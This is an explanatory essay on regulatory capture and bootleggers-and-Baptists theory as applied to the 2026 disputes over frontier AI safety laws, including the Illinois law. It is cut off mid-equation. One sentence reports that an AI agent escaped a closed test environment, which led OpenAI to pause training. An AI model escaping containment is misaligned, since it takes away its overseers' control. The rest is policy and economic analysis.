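# Bootleggers and Baptists, regulatory capture theory, and AI safety coalitions

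## AI safety rules and the question of who gains from them

AI safety rules are legal requirements meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or a system that its developers can no longer control. They apply mainly to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and several of these labs have asked governments to adopt them. Critics argue that the labs are acting out of self-interest, because a large firm can afford compliance costs that would put a small one out of business, and so may welcome regulation as protection from competitors. This criticism draws on two older theories from the economics of regulation. George Stigler held that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, and Bruce Yandle held that regulation lasts when moral campaigners ("Baptists") and profit-seekers ("bootleggers")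 both want it.

On November 30, 2026, the heads of rival labs asked for limits on AI within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei outlined a possible law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the labs and limits on the speed of development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) said this looked like a break with business history, since most companies have fought limits on competition. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which roughly means that an industry has turned regulation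 to its own advantage.

People who want AI regulated can also be suspicious of who gains from the rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) writes that Trump was foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The parties and what they have at stake

A frontier lab may gain from a rule because its rivals must obey it too. OpenAI makes this argument openly. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a closed test environment, and that the company said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If every lab had to pause in such a case, that disadvantage would be smaller. A lab could also gain from a rule that kept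 new competitors out. These two gains can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because in both cases a leading company asks the government to constrain other companies. A lab also stands to lose money, time and control over its release dates under such rules.

Technology companies also disagree about AI safety rules. When Illinois considered a safety law in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to its audit requirement (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

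Safety advocates are the people and groups outside the labs who campaign for rules to reduce severe risks from AI. If they are right about the danger, such rules lower the chance of disaster for them and everyone else. They may also gain donations, influence and a say in how officials apply the rules. They can also lose from regulation if a weak law replaces a stronger one. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would have set federal rules and barred state ones for three years, an override of state law known as preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers.

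Accelerationists want AI developed faster and oppose most rules on its development. Some are investors, some are officials, and Sacks has been both. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Investors in young AI companies gain when those companies can release products without needing permission. Officials may care more about competition with China, which they expect the United States to lose if it slows down. Both groups would be harmed if the safety advocates turned out to be right. Investors who stand to gain from defeating a rule have a financial interest, as do labs that would benefit from it, but this is easy to forget when only the rule's supporters have to explain their motives.

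Most current safety laws apply only above a threshold of revenue, spending or computing power, so a small developer can gain when its largest rivals take on duties that it escapes. But it worries that the exemption will not last. The Illinois General Assembly noted in its bill's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

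Makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot recall a model once other people have copies. A rule that held developers responsible for later uses would therefore burden them more than companies that run their models on their own computers. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small open-weight models because users can customize them in ways that leave few safeguards.

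The public is the largest party, though most people will never read an AI bill. A rule could raise the prices they pay or keep products off the market, but it could also lower their risk of catastrophe.

### The kinds of rule in dispute

"Regulation" covers requirements that differ greatly in what they demand, and the Illinois law of July 2026 contains several of them. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), the law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It addresses "catastrophic" risk, which it defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Together, the law and some federal proposals provide an example of each main kind of rule.

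- Disclosure of safety plans: from 2028, a large developer in Illinois must publish how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks.
- Incident reporting: a developer must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, against 15 days in California.
- Outside audits: a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* neither may have a financial interest in the other.
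- Liability: a Senate draft that Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported would place AI firms under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm.
- Licensing or approval before release: the same draft would let the federal government block models that it considers unsafe.

Some proposals are hard to classify. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines one that would require CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center, to evaluate each frontier model before release. On paper this resembles an approval requirement, but CAISI could not stop a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. How much force the requirement had would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to keep up.

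Who gains from a safety rule depends partly on what the rule requires. A company can write a safety plan in weeks and at modest cost, while an approval process can delay a finished product for as long as the regulator takes. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reported Sacks's warning of long queues of models awaiting approval. This is a serious objection to licensing but hardly applies to incident reports.

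The labs' own requests have also moved along this range. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that Anthropic had backed disclosure laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. He now wanted rules closer to the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for aircraft, with mandatory testing and a government power to block release. Amodei also wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness.

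### How a few gainers can outweigh many losers

The suspicion about the labs rests on public choice, the study of politics that assumes voters, officials and lobbies pursue their own interests, as buyers and sellers do. An economist who takes this approach first asks who will be better off under a rule and whether those people were able to bring it about, rather than what problem the rule is supposed to solve.

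Those who gain from a rule are often seeking a rent. In economics, a rent is income above what a competitive market would pay, and here it means such income when a government rule creates it. If a city allows only a hundred taxis where customers would support three hundred, the hundred drivers can charge more than they otherwise could, and the extra income is a rent.

Rents tend to disappear when competitors arrive, so those who earn them have reason to want an entry barrier, something that makes it harder for a new firm to enter a market than for an established firm to stay. Fixed costs can have this effect. If a safety audit cost every company $2 million, it would take 0.4 percent of the revenue of a firm with $500 million in sales and 20 percent of the revenue of a firm with $10 million. This is the mechanism Sacks has in mind. A revenue threshold is meant to prevent it by exempting the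 smaller firm from the audit. Companies do sometimes seek rules to raise their rivals' costs. The introduction to *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, gives the example of Hewlett-Packard, which pushed for stricter environmental controls.

The economist Mancur Olson offered an explanation for why a democracy would adopt a rule that enriches a few firms at everyone else's expense. He argued that a few people with a lot to gain can organize more easily than many people who each have a little to lose, which is now known as the collective action problem.

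A rule that costs ten million people $1 each and gives two firms $5 million each transfers $10 million from the people to the firms. The firms have a large political advantage in a fight over such a rule. If a lobbying campaign costs $1 million, either firm could fund it alone and still come out $4 million ahead, and the two need only talk to each other to split the bill. The ten million losers could fund a campaign of the same size for ten cents each, and each would save a dollar if it succeeded. But no single person's ten cents decides the outcome, so each person is better off keeping the dime whether or not the others pay. Most people will never get as far as this calculation, because finding out that the rule exists takes more than a dollar's worth of time. Anthony Downs called this rational ignorance.

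If the rule instead costs each person $3, the losses rise to $30 million while the firms still gain only $10 million, so society is $20 million poorer. The firms have the same reasons to lobby for the rule, and $3 is still too little to prompt anyone to oppose it. A rule can therefore pass even though it does far more harm than good.

In the same collection, the economist Sam Peltzman describes a similar case that he witnessed. In 1970 and 1971 he served on a White House committee that wanted more competition in American freight. Regulated prices had brought rents to truckers and their unionized workers, while businesses that shipped goods paid high rates. The truckers and their union lobbied hard to keep the system, and the Republican leader in the House had the reform killed on the grounds that most of the 435 representatives had truckers and union members in their districts. Olson's argument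 explains the truckers' lobbying, but it explains less well why the railroads, which were few and large and stood to gain from reform, did not actively lobby for it. Peltzman's explanation is that established interests often prefer arrangements they know. He adds that Congress still enacted everything on the committee's list within a decade.

The same arithmetic also works against useful rules. In the reverse of the example, a rule gives ten million people $3 each and costs two firms $5 million each. Society would be $20 million better off, but the firms would have a strong reason to fight the rule, and each beneficiary would have little reason to defend it. On its face, an AI safety rule looks more like this second case. Any reduction in the risk of catastrophe is spread thinly over everyone, while the direct costs fall on roughly five frontier labs, by the Institute for Security and Technology's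 count. A simple public choice analysis would therefore predict that the labs would fight such rules, and Peltzman notes that industries often resist new regulation, perhaps in most cases. The labs that ask for regulation may expect a rent that outweighs the cost, want protection from a race that no lab can leave on its own, or believe what they say about the danger. The example also leaves out the wealthy investors and senior officials who oppose these rules and can easily make themselves heard.

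### Motive, benefit and merit

People debating AI safety rules often treat three questions as one: why people support a rule, whom it benefits, and whether it is good. Each question requires different evidence. Researchers could study motives by looking at what supporters do when their position goes against their own interests. They could find out who benefits by comparing profits, prices and the number of new companies with and without the rule. Judging the rule itself requires weighing the harm it prevents against all its drawbacks, including any loss of competition.

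These questions can have almost any combination of answers. A lab may sincerely fear its own technology and also profit from a rule, or it may back a rule cynically and then suffer under a stricter regulator than it expected. If the rule that costs ten million people $1 each also spares each of them $5 worth of illness, the public is $4 a head better off. The two firms still collect their $5 million, and greed may be the only reason they lobbied. Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants. Large chains probably find it easier than family businesses to comply with food safety rules, and those rules may somewhat limit how many restaurants open, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 of them and diners are better off with the rules.

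Sacks's point about fixed costs is about who benefits from the rules. It would not show that the labs' fears are insincere or that the rules would fail to make anyone safer. Amodei's reply, as Kahn reports it, is also about who benefits. He said that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a threshold. Even if that is true, the rules could still be useless. VandeHei and Allen err in the other direction when they suggest that perhaps we should believe the labs, since even sincere people can misjudge a danger or propose a poor remedy for it.

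Supporters of regulation question motives too. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress had failed to act because many of its members were captive to interests that profit from an unregulated industry. His claim about Congress, even if true, is little evidence of the quality of the Illinois law. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped to shape the law and was more critical of it. He told Dougherty that the law's auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own safety plan, and that a developer could follow its plan completely and still release something dangerous.

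## Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation

In 1962 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Claire Friedland published a study of electric utilities that found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers. Lancieri and colleagues see this result as the inspiration for Stigler's later theory, because it raised the question of why governments would keep regulation if it fails at its stated purpose. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler answered that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for themselves, and that its design and operation mainly benefit them. He acknowledged exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but considered them rare.

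Most economists at the time saw regulation as a remedy for market failures, cases in which free markets serve the public badly. Stigler analyzed it as a product that industries demand and political parties supply in exchange for votes and money.

### What industries want from the state

Unlike a company, the state can force people to pay and to obey. Stigler describes four ways an industry can profit from this power.

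- Subsidy: the government pays the industry directly. Domestic airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies by 1968, whether or not they carried mail.
- Control of entry: the government limits who may compete. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.
- Control of substitutes and complements: butter producers would like the government to suppress margarine, which replaces butter, and to encourage bread, which people eat with it.
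- Price-fixing: the government stops firms from undercutting each other. A ban on paying interest on checking accounts, for example, kept banks from competing for most of their depositors.

Stigler argued that industries usually prefer control of entry to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. His example was the limit on oil imports, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. He supposed that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as much. If fifty refiners split that sum, each gets $50 million, but if the money attracts fifty more, each gets only $25 million. The official reason for the quotas was national defense. Stigler replied that a tariff would also have protected domestic oil, and the Treasury would have kept the proceeds.

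This argument depends on how easily newcomers can enter an industry. Owners of oil-producing land would have been equally happy with cash, because nobody can create more such land. Some other industries, such as domestic service, have little use for entry control because the government could never enforce it.

Stigler's general hypothesis was that every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry. He pointed to interstate trucking, where the number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in the late 1960s even though freight traffic grew enormously. He also cited a finding by Sam Peltzman, his former doctoral student, that federal deposit insurance, which a new bank effectively needed, had cut the rate of entry into banking by 60 percent. Stigler had earlier believed that regulation mostly had no effect. In an essay quoted by the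 blog Conversable Economist, Peltzman recalls that Stigler first responded to the finding by asking for another six months' work and "the right answer".

Critics of the frontier labs rely on this part of the theory. A subsidy for AI development would attract new competitors, while a costly license could keep them away.

### Why politicians supply it

An industry gains less from such a rule than everyone else loses, so Stigler expected voters to reject it if they understood it and could vote on it directly. He wrote that his theory would be wrong if voters knowingly approved the oil quotas. But voting on every such question would be far too expensive, so people elect representatives and give them wide discretion.

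Markets and elections also treat interest in a subject differently. A company that ships a lot of freight "votes" on railroads and trucks every day through its spending, while people who ship nothing do not vote. In an election, people can vote whether or not they ship freight, and most remain rationally ignorant of freight policy, in Downs's sense. Stigler concluded that politics acts on the strong preferences of majorities, and on many strong preferences of minorities, but ignores weak preferences.

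If a representative resisted every special favor and ten large industries lost theirs, each industry would work to elect someone more obliging. The representative could not count on a majority of voters to oppose all the favors, because a voter who dislikes oil quotas may want farm subsidies or a local navy shipyard.

Political parties also have expenses, both during and between elections. An industry can offer them votes, campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers. It can also reward politicians indirectly. Stigler suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because any company can give business to a congressman's law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a physician. Competition between parties limits how much they can demand, since voters and industries can turn to another party if one demands too much.

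Economists often criticized the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads and trucks, for favoring the railroads. Stigler thought this was like criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. In his view, lecturing the commissioners would achieve nothing unless someone also changed the political support they depended on and the rewards they received.

### The truck-weight test

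Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking freight from the railroads, mainly over short distances, and the railroads wanted to hold them back. He used regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with each of several factors while the others stay the same. The outcome, or dependent variable, was a state's maximum truck weight, which he analyzed separately for four-wheel and six-wheel trucks. He used three explanatory variables:

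- Farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers. Farmers wanted to use heavy trucks and had political influence.
- The average distance that railroads carried freight. Trucks competed less well on long hauls, so railroads with long hauls had less reason to oppose them.
- The percentage of highways with a high-quality surface. The public had less reason to fear that heavy trucks would damage good roads.

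He expected weight limits to increase with all three variables, and they did. The table gives each variable's t-value, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if its t-value is about 2 or more. R² is the share of the variation in weight limits between states that the three variables together account for.

| | Four-wheel trucks | Six-wheel trucks |
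|---|---|---|
| States | 48 | 46 |
| Farm trucks (t-value) | 3.99 | 2.01 |
| Length of rail haul (t-value) | 2.77 | 2.97 |
| Road quality (t-value) | about 3 | 1.15 |
| R² | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Stigler wrote that all three variables were significant, but this is true only for four-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks, road quality is far from significant and farm trucks are borderline. The length of rail haul, which matters most for the claim about railroads, is significant for both. An extra 100 miles of average haul was associated with a four-wheel weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher.

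The four-wheel equation predicts a limit of about 30,000 pounds in New York, which allowed 33,600, and about 19,600 pounds in Louisiana, which allowed only 13,400. Stigler found the plainest sign of the railroads' involvement in Louisiana and Texas. Both states let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler left both states out of the six-wheel regression because he could not convert their limits on cargo into limits on total weight.

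A legislature that cared only about safety might have produced the same correlation. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that sparsely populated states need longer rail hauls and that heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. Densely populated New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts all allowed at least 30,000 pounds, which counts against this explanation, though their good roads may account for that. Stigler's regression cannot separate the two explanations because it leaves out population density.

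### The licensing test

In his other test, Stigler examined when states began to license eleven occupations, including barbers, lawyers and physicians. A license is a powerful entry barrier because practicing without one is a crime. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it made up more of the workforce, which would give it more votes, and if more of its members lived in large cities, where they could organize more easily.

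This evidence is weaker. Of the 22 estimated effects, Stigler counted nine as significant, all in the direction he expected. Two of the nine, with t-values of 1.94 and 1.70, are significant only by a looser standard than usual. R² ranged from 0.007 for embalmers to 0.33 for veterinarians. When he combined all the occupations, city living was clearly associated with earlier licensing, but the size of the occupation made no significant difference. Stigler admitted that the results were not robust and partly blamed his data. For instance, he had used the number of barbers in 1930, although 14 states were already licensing them by 1910.

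Stigler also compared occupations using figures from 1960. Licensed occupations had an average income of $8,741, compared with $5,768 for unlicensed ones, which fits the idea that better-paid groups have more to gain from licensing. But if his theory is right, licensing should itself raise incomes, and he simply assumed that the gap existed beforehand. He also found that members of licensed occupations were less likely to work for businesses, which would have had a reason to oppose licensing. As with the trucks, Carrigan and Coglianese offer a public-interest explanation. States may have licensed occupations first where many people bought and sold their services, because customers there most needed protection from bad practitioners.

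### What industries do not get

Stigler believed that an industry gets only some of what it would want from regulation. He described three limits, and the most important for AI policy is that politics favors small firms. A firm's influence in a market depends on how much it produces, but even small firms have some political influence, so they tend to get more from regulation than their share of output would bring them. When the government set oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day. The percentage fell steadily with size, to 3.8 percent for the largest refineries.

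Regulation also brings procedures and delay. Stigler cited an estimate that these raised the price of natural gas sold across state lines by 5 to 6 percent compared with gas sold within a state. Regulation also lets outsiders influence an industry's decisions. For example, the government allocated television channels to many small communities, although a different allocation would have earned broadcasters more.

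The oil quotas complicate the use of Stigler's theory against AI safety laws. If AI policy followed the same pattern, a law would treat small developers more gently, as the Illinois law does by reserving its heaviest duties for large ones. But the small refiners were already in business and could lobby, unlike companies that have not yet been founded, and Stigler expected regulation to hold back new firms. He also thought that limits on mutual funds' selling expenses would restrict the growth of small funds and help large ones. So his theory's prediction for small firms depends a good deal on whether they are already organized when the government writes the rule.

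### Peltzman's compromise and Becker's pressure groups

In 1976 Peltzman put Stigler's theory into mathematical form and changed its conclusion. In his model, a regulator chooses a price *p* to maximize political support, M(*p*, π), where π is the industry's profit. Support falls when the price rises, because consumers dislike paying more, and rises with profit, because the industry rewards the regulator. Profit is zero at the competitive price, grows to a maximum at the monopoly price, and then falls as too many customers stop buying.

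The regulator should keep raising the price until the support lost among consumers equals the support gained from the industry:

−∂M/∂*p* = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/d*p*)

At the monopoly price, a small change in price makes almost no difference to profit, so dπ/d*p* is zero and the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is still positive because consumers object to high prices. The regulator can therefore gain support by cutting the price slightly, and will never choose the monopoly price. At the competitive price, the first increase brings the industry a lot of profit. If this gains the regulator more support from the industry than it loses among consumers, the regulator will set a price between the competitive and monopoly levels.

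Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units when the price is *p* dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. The competitive price is $20, and the monopoly price is $60, which brings a profit of $1,600. Suppose also that the regulator loses as much support from consumers when the price rises by $1 as it gains from the industry when profit rises by $40. The first dollar above $20 adds about $80 in profit, so the regulator allows it. Each further dollar adds less, and at $40 the next one would add only about $40, so the regulator stops there. The industry earns $1,200, or three-quarters of the monopoly profit, from half the price increase. If consumers had no political weight, the regulator would choose $60, the result a strict reading of Stigler suggests. If they had twice the weight assumed here, the price would stay at $20.

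In this model, regulation can also help consumers. A regulator would lower the price in an industry already charging the monopoly price and, as in Stigler's examples, raise it in a competitive one. Carrigan and Coglianese stress that Peltzman's regulator seeks support from all the groups involved, so no group necessarily gets everything it wants.

Gary Becker, also of the University of Chicago, focused on the competition between groups rather than on the regulator. In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983), the outcome depends on how efficiently each group produces political pressure, how much influence extra pressure brings, how many people belong to each group, and the deadweight cost of the policy. A deadweight cost is a loss to some people that nobody else gains, such as the $20 million that society lost when the two firms' rule cost each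 person $3. When this cost rises, the firms gain less for each dollar the public loses, so they have less reason to lobby and the public has more reason to resist. Even so, wasteful favors can succeed if the winners are much better organized. Becker thought this reconciled the two main views of government, because the same competition that rewards powerful groups also favors policies that correct market failures.

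### What would contradict the theory

Stigler's theory predicts that the winners will be groups whose members each have a lot at stake and can organize at low cost, and that these groups will often ask for limits on entry. In a 1975 book, he wrote that the theory would be contradicted if a group with larger benefits and lower political costs lost to a group with smaller benefits and higher costs. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter quotes this passage in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, but rejects its further claim that a law's effects reveal its purpose. Researchers can test the theory this way only if they measure the costs of organizing before they know who won. Otherwise, they can always decide that the losers must have been harder to organize.

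Deregulation looks like a failure of the theory by this standard. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States removed many of its controls on entry and prices in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications. Cary Coglianese, writing in ProMarket in 2021, notes that it is hard to explain the repeal of these rules with a theory in which incumbents use regulation to block competitors. The truckers were well organized and had a lot at stake, but they lost to a much more scattered group of customers.

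Peltzman's account of that defeat suggests how the theory might still hold. Gerald Ford, as a House leader, stopped the freight reform of 1971. As president a few years later, he made the same reform his economists' highest priority. By then inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the government was covering billions of dollars in railroad losses. This fits Becker's idea that waste encourages opposition. But if the theory can explain both the creation of an entry barrier and its removal, neither event is strong evidence for it.

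The rapid spread of rules on pollution, workplace safety and consumer products in the 1970s was also a problem for Stigler's theory, because the industries concerned usually opposed them. In the same collection, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal rulemaking from 2009 to 2012, calls Stigler's claim false as a general rule. One of his examples is a 2014 requirement for rearview cameras in new cars, which carmakers strenuously opposed and officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Sunstein accepts that companies sometimes want rules that force their rivals to match what they already do, but adds that such rules may still be good for the public.

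Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and its supporting research. Carrigan and Coglianese list four weaknesses. One is the thin evidence. Another is that Stigler exaggerated the power of business, although they think it unfair to hold him to the words "as a rule" when he also wrote that large industries do not always get what they want. He also made little effort to distinguish legislators from agency officials, who face different incentives, and he assumed that officials act from a narrow range of selfish motives. A public-spirited agency may, for example, inspect established firms less often than new ones because it knows from experience that the established firms follow the rules, and an observer could easily mistake this for industry influence.

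Peltzman later called Stigler's picture of the captured regulator "overstated but highly provocative" and proposed a more limited version, in which industries often resist the creation of regulation but usually have a prominent part in its operation. On this view, the frontier labs' requests for safety laws would be unusual, but their influence over how agencies apply those laws would be much more ordinary. That influence could be considerable even if the labs had sincerely wanted the laws.

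## Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists

If industries often resist regulation, as Peltzman thought, the cases in which they welcome it need an explanation. Bruce Yandle, an economist at Clemson University, came across such cases after he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a presidential advisory body, in 1976. He reviewed rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency and other federal agencies. Yandle recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that he had believed regulators wasted money because nobody had taught them economics. Petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a single target for the whole plant would have achieved as much at far lower cost. But he found that many regulators knew economics quite well, and that some people in the affected industries feared he would get rid of the rules.

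Yandle concluded that regulators were trying to keep down their own costs, not society's. A simple, uniform rule leaves less room for mistakes and is easier to enforce, and a regulator who looks after the industries in a legislator's district avoids trouble with Congress. Companies and workers wanted protection from competition, new technology and losses, which a carefully written rule could provide while appearing to serve only the public. Yandle named his theory after two groups that gain when a state closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the law for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, get a day without legal competition.

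The 1983 article is mostly about when deregulation is possible and spends only a few sentences on the bootleggers. In *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle*, edited by Boudreaux and Meiners (2020), the economist Richard McKenzie traces the idea to Yandle's youth in Georgia, where people commonly talked about bootleggers who supported the churches' campaigns. So the original example came from local lore rather than from a case Yandle had documented.

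In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle made a stronger claim than he had sixteen years earlier. He argued that lasting social regulation (of health, safety and the environment, for example) develops when both groups demand it, and that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough alone. He called this a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman, who had explained which interests win but not why politicians and lobbies put so much effort into arguing about the public good. AI safety rules have both moral campaigners and large companies among their supporters, so the theory appeals to critics of those rules. The investor Marc Andreessen has applied it to AI safety rules.

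### What each group contributes

Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public. A legislator can tell voters that a bill protects the Sabbath, but cannot easily tell them that it will enrich bootleggers. Bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on lobbying and campaigns. They are much less visible than the Baptists, which suits both sides.

Baptists also help bootleggers by monitoring enforcement. A Sunday closing law does little for a bootlegger if bars ignore it and the police do not care. Baptists who complain about every open bar protect the bootlegger's market without being paid.

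Bootleggers and Baptists both support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but a ban on drinking it would take away the bootleggers' customers. Baptists might be happy with either. Yandle therefore thought that bootleggers care most about the details of a regulation, while Baptists may care more about the principle. This suggests that supporters' motives can be inferred from how they respond when the details change. A frontier lab that drops its support for a safety bill after an amendment removes the lab's commercial advantage looks more like a bootlegger than one that continues to support it.

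Motives are harder to infer from a law's results. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Blue Laws and Other Cases of Bootlegger/Baptist Influence in Beer Regulation* cites research by Michael Lovenheim and Daniel Steefel, who found that fatal road accidents changed little in states that repealed their Sunday sales bans. The center sees bootlegger influence behind laws that otherwise seem ineffective. But many Baptists wanted to keep the Sabbath holy regardless of the effect on road accidents, so the laws could have survived without bootleggers.

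### Scrubbers, owls and Kyoto

Yandle's best case is a requirement that Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1977. Every new coal-fired power plant had to install a scrubber, a costly device that removes sulfur dioxide from exhaust gas, even if the plant burned low-sulfur coal. Otherwise, a utility could have reduced its sulfur pollution by buying low-sulfur coal from the western states. Once it had to pay for a scrubber anyway, it had less reason to buy western coal, which helped the producers of high-sulfur coal in the East. According to Yandle, those producers and most environmental groups celebrated the law. Western miners and electricity customers lost money, and in some cases people who wanted cleaner air lost too. The case is persuasive because a cheaper rule could have served the same purpose, and the choice of rule was worth a lot to one identifiable group.

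From cases like this Yandle drew several signs that such a coalition may be at work:

- The rule requires a particular technology instead of a result, such as a limit on total emissions.
- New or expanding plants face stricter standards than existing ones.
- A grandfather clause lets existing producers carry on under the old rules.
- New plants must go through a special review.

A company that already uses the required technology, or owns the patent on it, gains when everyone else has to buy it. A limit on emissions would reward the firm that found the cheapest way to comply. Yandle also remarked that only economists lobby for taxes on pollution, and only if someone else will pay them.

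These signs can have innocent causes, and Yandle's earlier article gives one. Checking whether a plant has a scrubber is easier than measuring its emissions, so a regulator who wants to avoid mistakes may prefer the scrubber rule even without pressure from the coal industry. Old plants may also get easier terms because adding equipment to a finished plant often costs more than building it in from the start. The Illinois AI law, with its revenue threshold, does not favor existing producers in this way.

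The evidence is thinner for the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers to protect the bird, and lumber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but it could sell the rest of its timber at the higher price. Yandle quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, 81 percent more than a year earlier. This shows that Weyerhaeuser benefited, but a company can profit from a court decision it did nothing to bring about. More tellingly, Yandle reports that Weyerhaeuser employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own.

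His third case is the Kyoto protocol of 1997, in which industrialized countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. Members of Congress from oil-producing areas were then attacking a federal subsidy of 5.4 cents a gallon for ethanol, a fuel made from corn. The National Corn Growers Association responded by celebrating Earth Day and praising ethanol's effect on global warming. The secretary of agriculture made the same argument, and the subsidy survived. Yandle described this as bootleggers in Baptist costumes. He also noted companies that expected to profit from the protocol. Enron's renewable energy division hoped to sell more solar power, and Shell, which had left a coalition opposed to the protocol, was promoting natural gas in countries that relied on coal.

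The ethanol story is a good example of an industry borrowing a moral argument. It is weaker evidence about Kyoto itself, because the corn growers were defending an existing subsidy. The protocol had both sincere and corporate supporters, but the United States never ratified it. Coal companies had strong reason to oppose it because they stood to lose the most.

### Four kinds of coalition

In their 2014 book *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle and his grandson, the economist Adam Smith, distinguished four ways the two groups interact. The John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the Growth of Social Regulation* (2015) briefly defines them, and Sloboda's review of the book, *Bootleggers and Baptists* (2017), adds examples.

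- Covert: bootleggers adopt the language of Baptists. An industry may ask for limits on imports, for instance, on the ground that foreign goods are of poor quality and consumers need protection from them.
- Noncooperative: both groups pursue the same rule separately.
- Cooperative: bootleggers directly support Baptist groups, or the two campaign together. Large retailers, insurers, unions and health care activists formed such an alliance behind the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010.
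- Coordinated: a political leader brings the groups together. President Clinton did this with the housing industry and activists who wanted more people to own homes.

Sloboda describes the noncooperative form somewhat differently, as a split within one of the groups. Companies with a new technology might side with a moral campaign against older companies in their own industry.

All four forms count as bootlegger and Baptist coalitions, but they imply different things about the Baptists' conduct. In the noncooperative form, the Baptists may not even know that the bootleggers exist. In the covert form, there may be no Baptists at all. If a lab and a safety group support the same bill, their shared support is evidence only of the noncooperative form. Anyone who alleges more should be able to point to payments, joint planning or false statements. Even a paid coalition may support a rule that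 benefits the public.

The definitions also leave some room for confusion. *Bootleggers, Baptists Cause Economic Losses*, in Carolina Journal, quotes Smith and Yandle's description of Baptists as groups with an "avowed higher moral purpose". A bootlegger who adopts Baptist language also avows such a purpose, so an observer has to judge sincerity to tell the two apart.

### What moral support is worth

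Bootleggers may find it profitable to pay for Baptist support. Shogren (1990) modeled this choice mathematically in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers* and found that the best subsidy is greater than zero except under certain conditions. The subsidy creates what he called a moral smoke screen, because money spent pursuing a rent looks like public-interest campaigning. Researchers who count only open lobbying may therefore underestimate rent-seeking.

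The following contest is an illustration with invented numbers, not Shogren's own model. A bootlegger values a rule at 100, its opponents spend a fixed 25, and its chance of winning is E/(E + 25), where E is the amount it spends. Its expected net gain is

100 × E/(E + 25) − E

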